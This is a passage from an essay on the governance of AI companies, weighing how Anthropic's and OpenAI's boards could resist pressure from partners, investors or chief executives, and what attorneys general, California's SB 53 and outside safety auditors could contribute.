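Anthropic has several powerful partners. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in it. Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, according to Nolan (2026). If one of them tried to pressure the board, Anthropic could turn to the others, though moving large AI systems between suppliers takes time.

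Anthropic's need for money gives outsiders another kind of leverage. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at about $800 billion and its available funds at $131 billion, so it must keep growing or raising money. Google promised up to $40 billion more in April 2026, but $30 billion of that depends on milestones. If customers and investors started to back away after a sudden firing, Anthropic would be under pressure even if no supplier made a threat.

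### Who outside could back the board?

OpenAI's directors could ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, for support. Neither could make researchers stay, but a public statement that the directors were acting within their rights might have reassured some employees in 2023, when the only prominent people speaking publicly were Altman's friends and investors. Anthropic is not a charity, so the two attorneys general don't supervise it in the same way.

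A California law, SB 53, also lets the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety policy. That is a small sum for either company, but a finding that the company had broken its policy could still be useful to directors because it would come from outside the boardroom.

Outside auditors could do more. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the month. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

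OpenAI's directors had no independent report to cite in 2023. If an auditor had already checked whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review and what the legal department had said about it, the directors could have given the findings to Nadella and the staff on the afternoon they fired Altman, without exposing Murati.

But the companies made these commitments voluntarily and will choose their own auditors. An auditor who checks whether safety reviews take place may never ask whether the chief executive misquoted one director to another, one of the old board's most serious complaints. The directors would also need to receive the auditor's findings directly. Otherwise, a chief executive they no longer trusted could decide which findings they saw.
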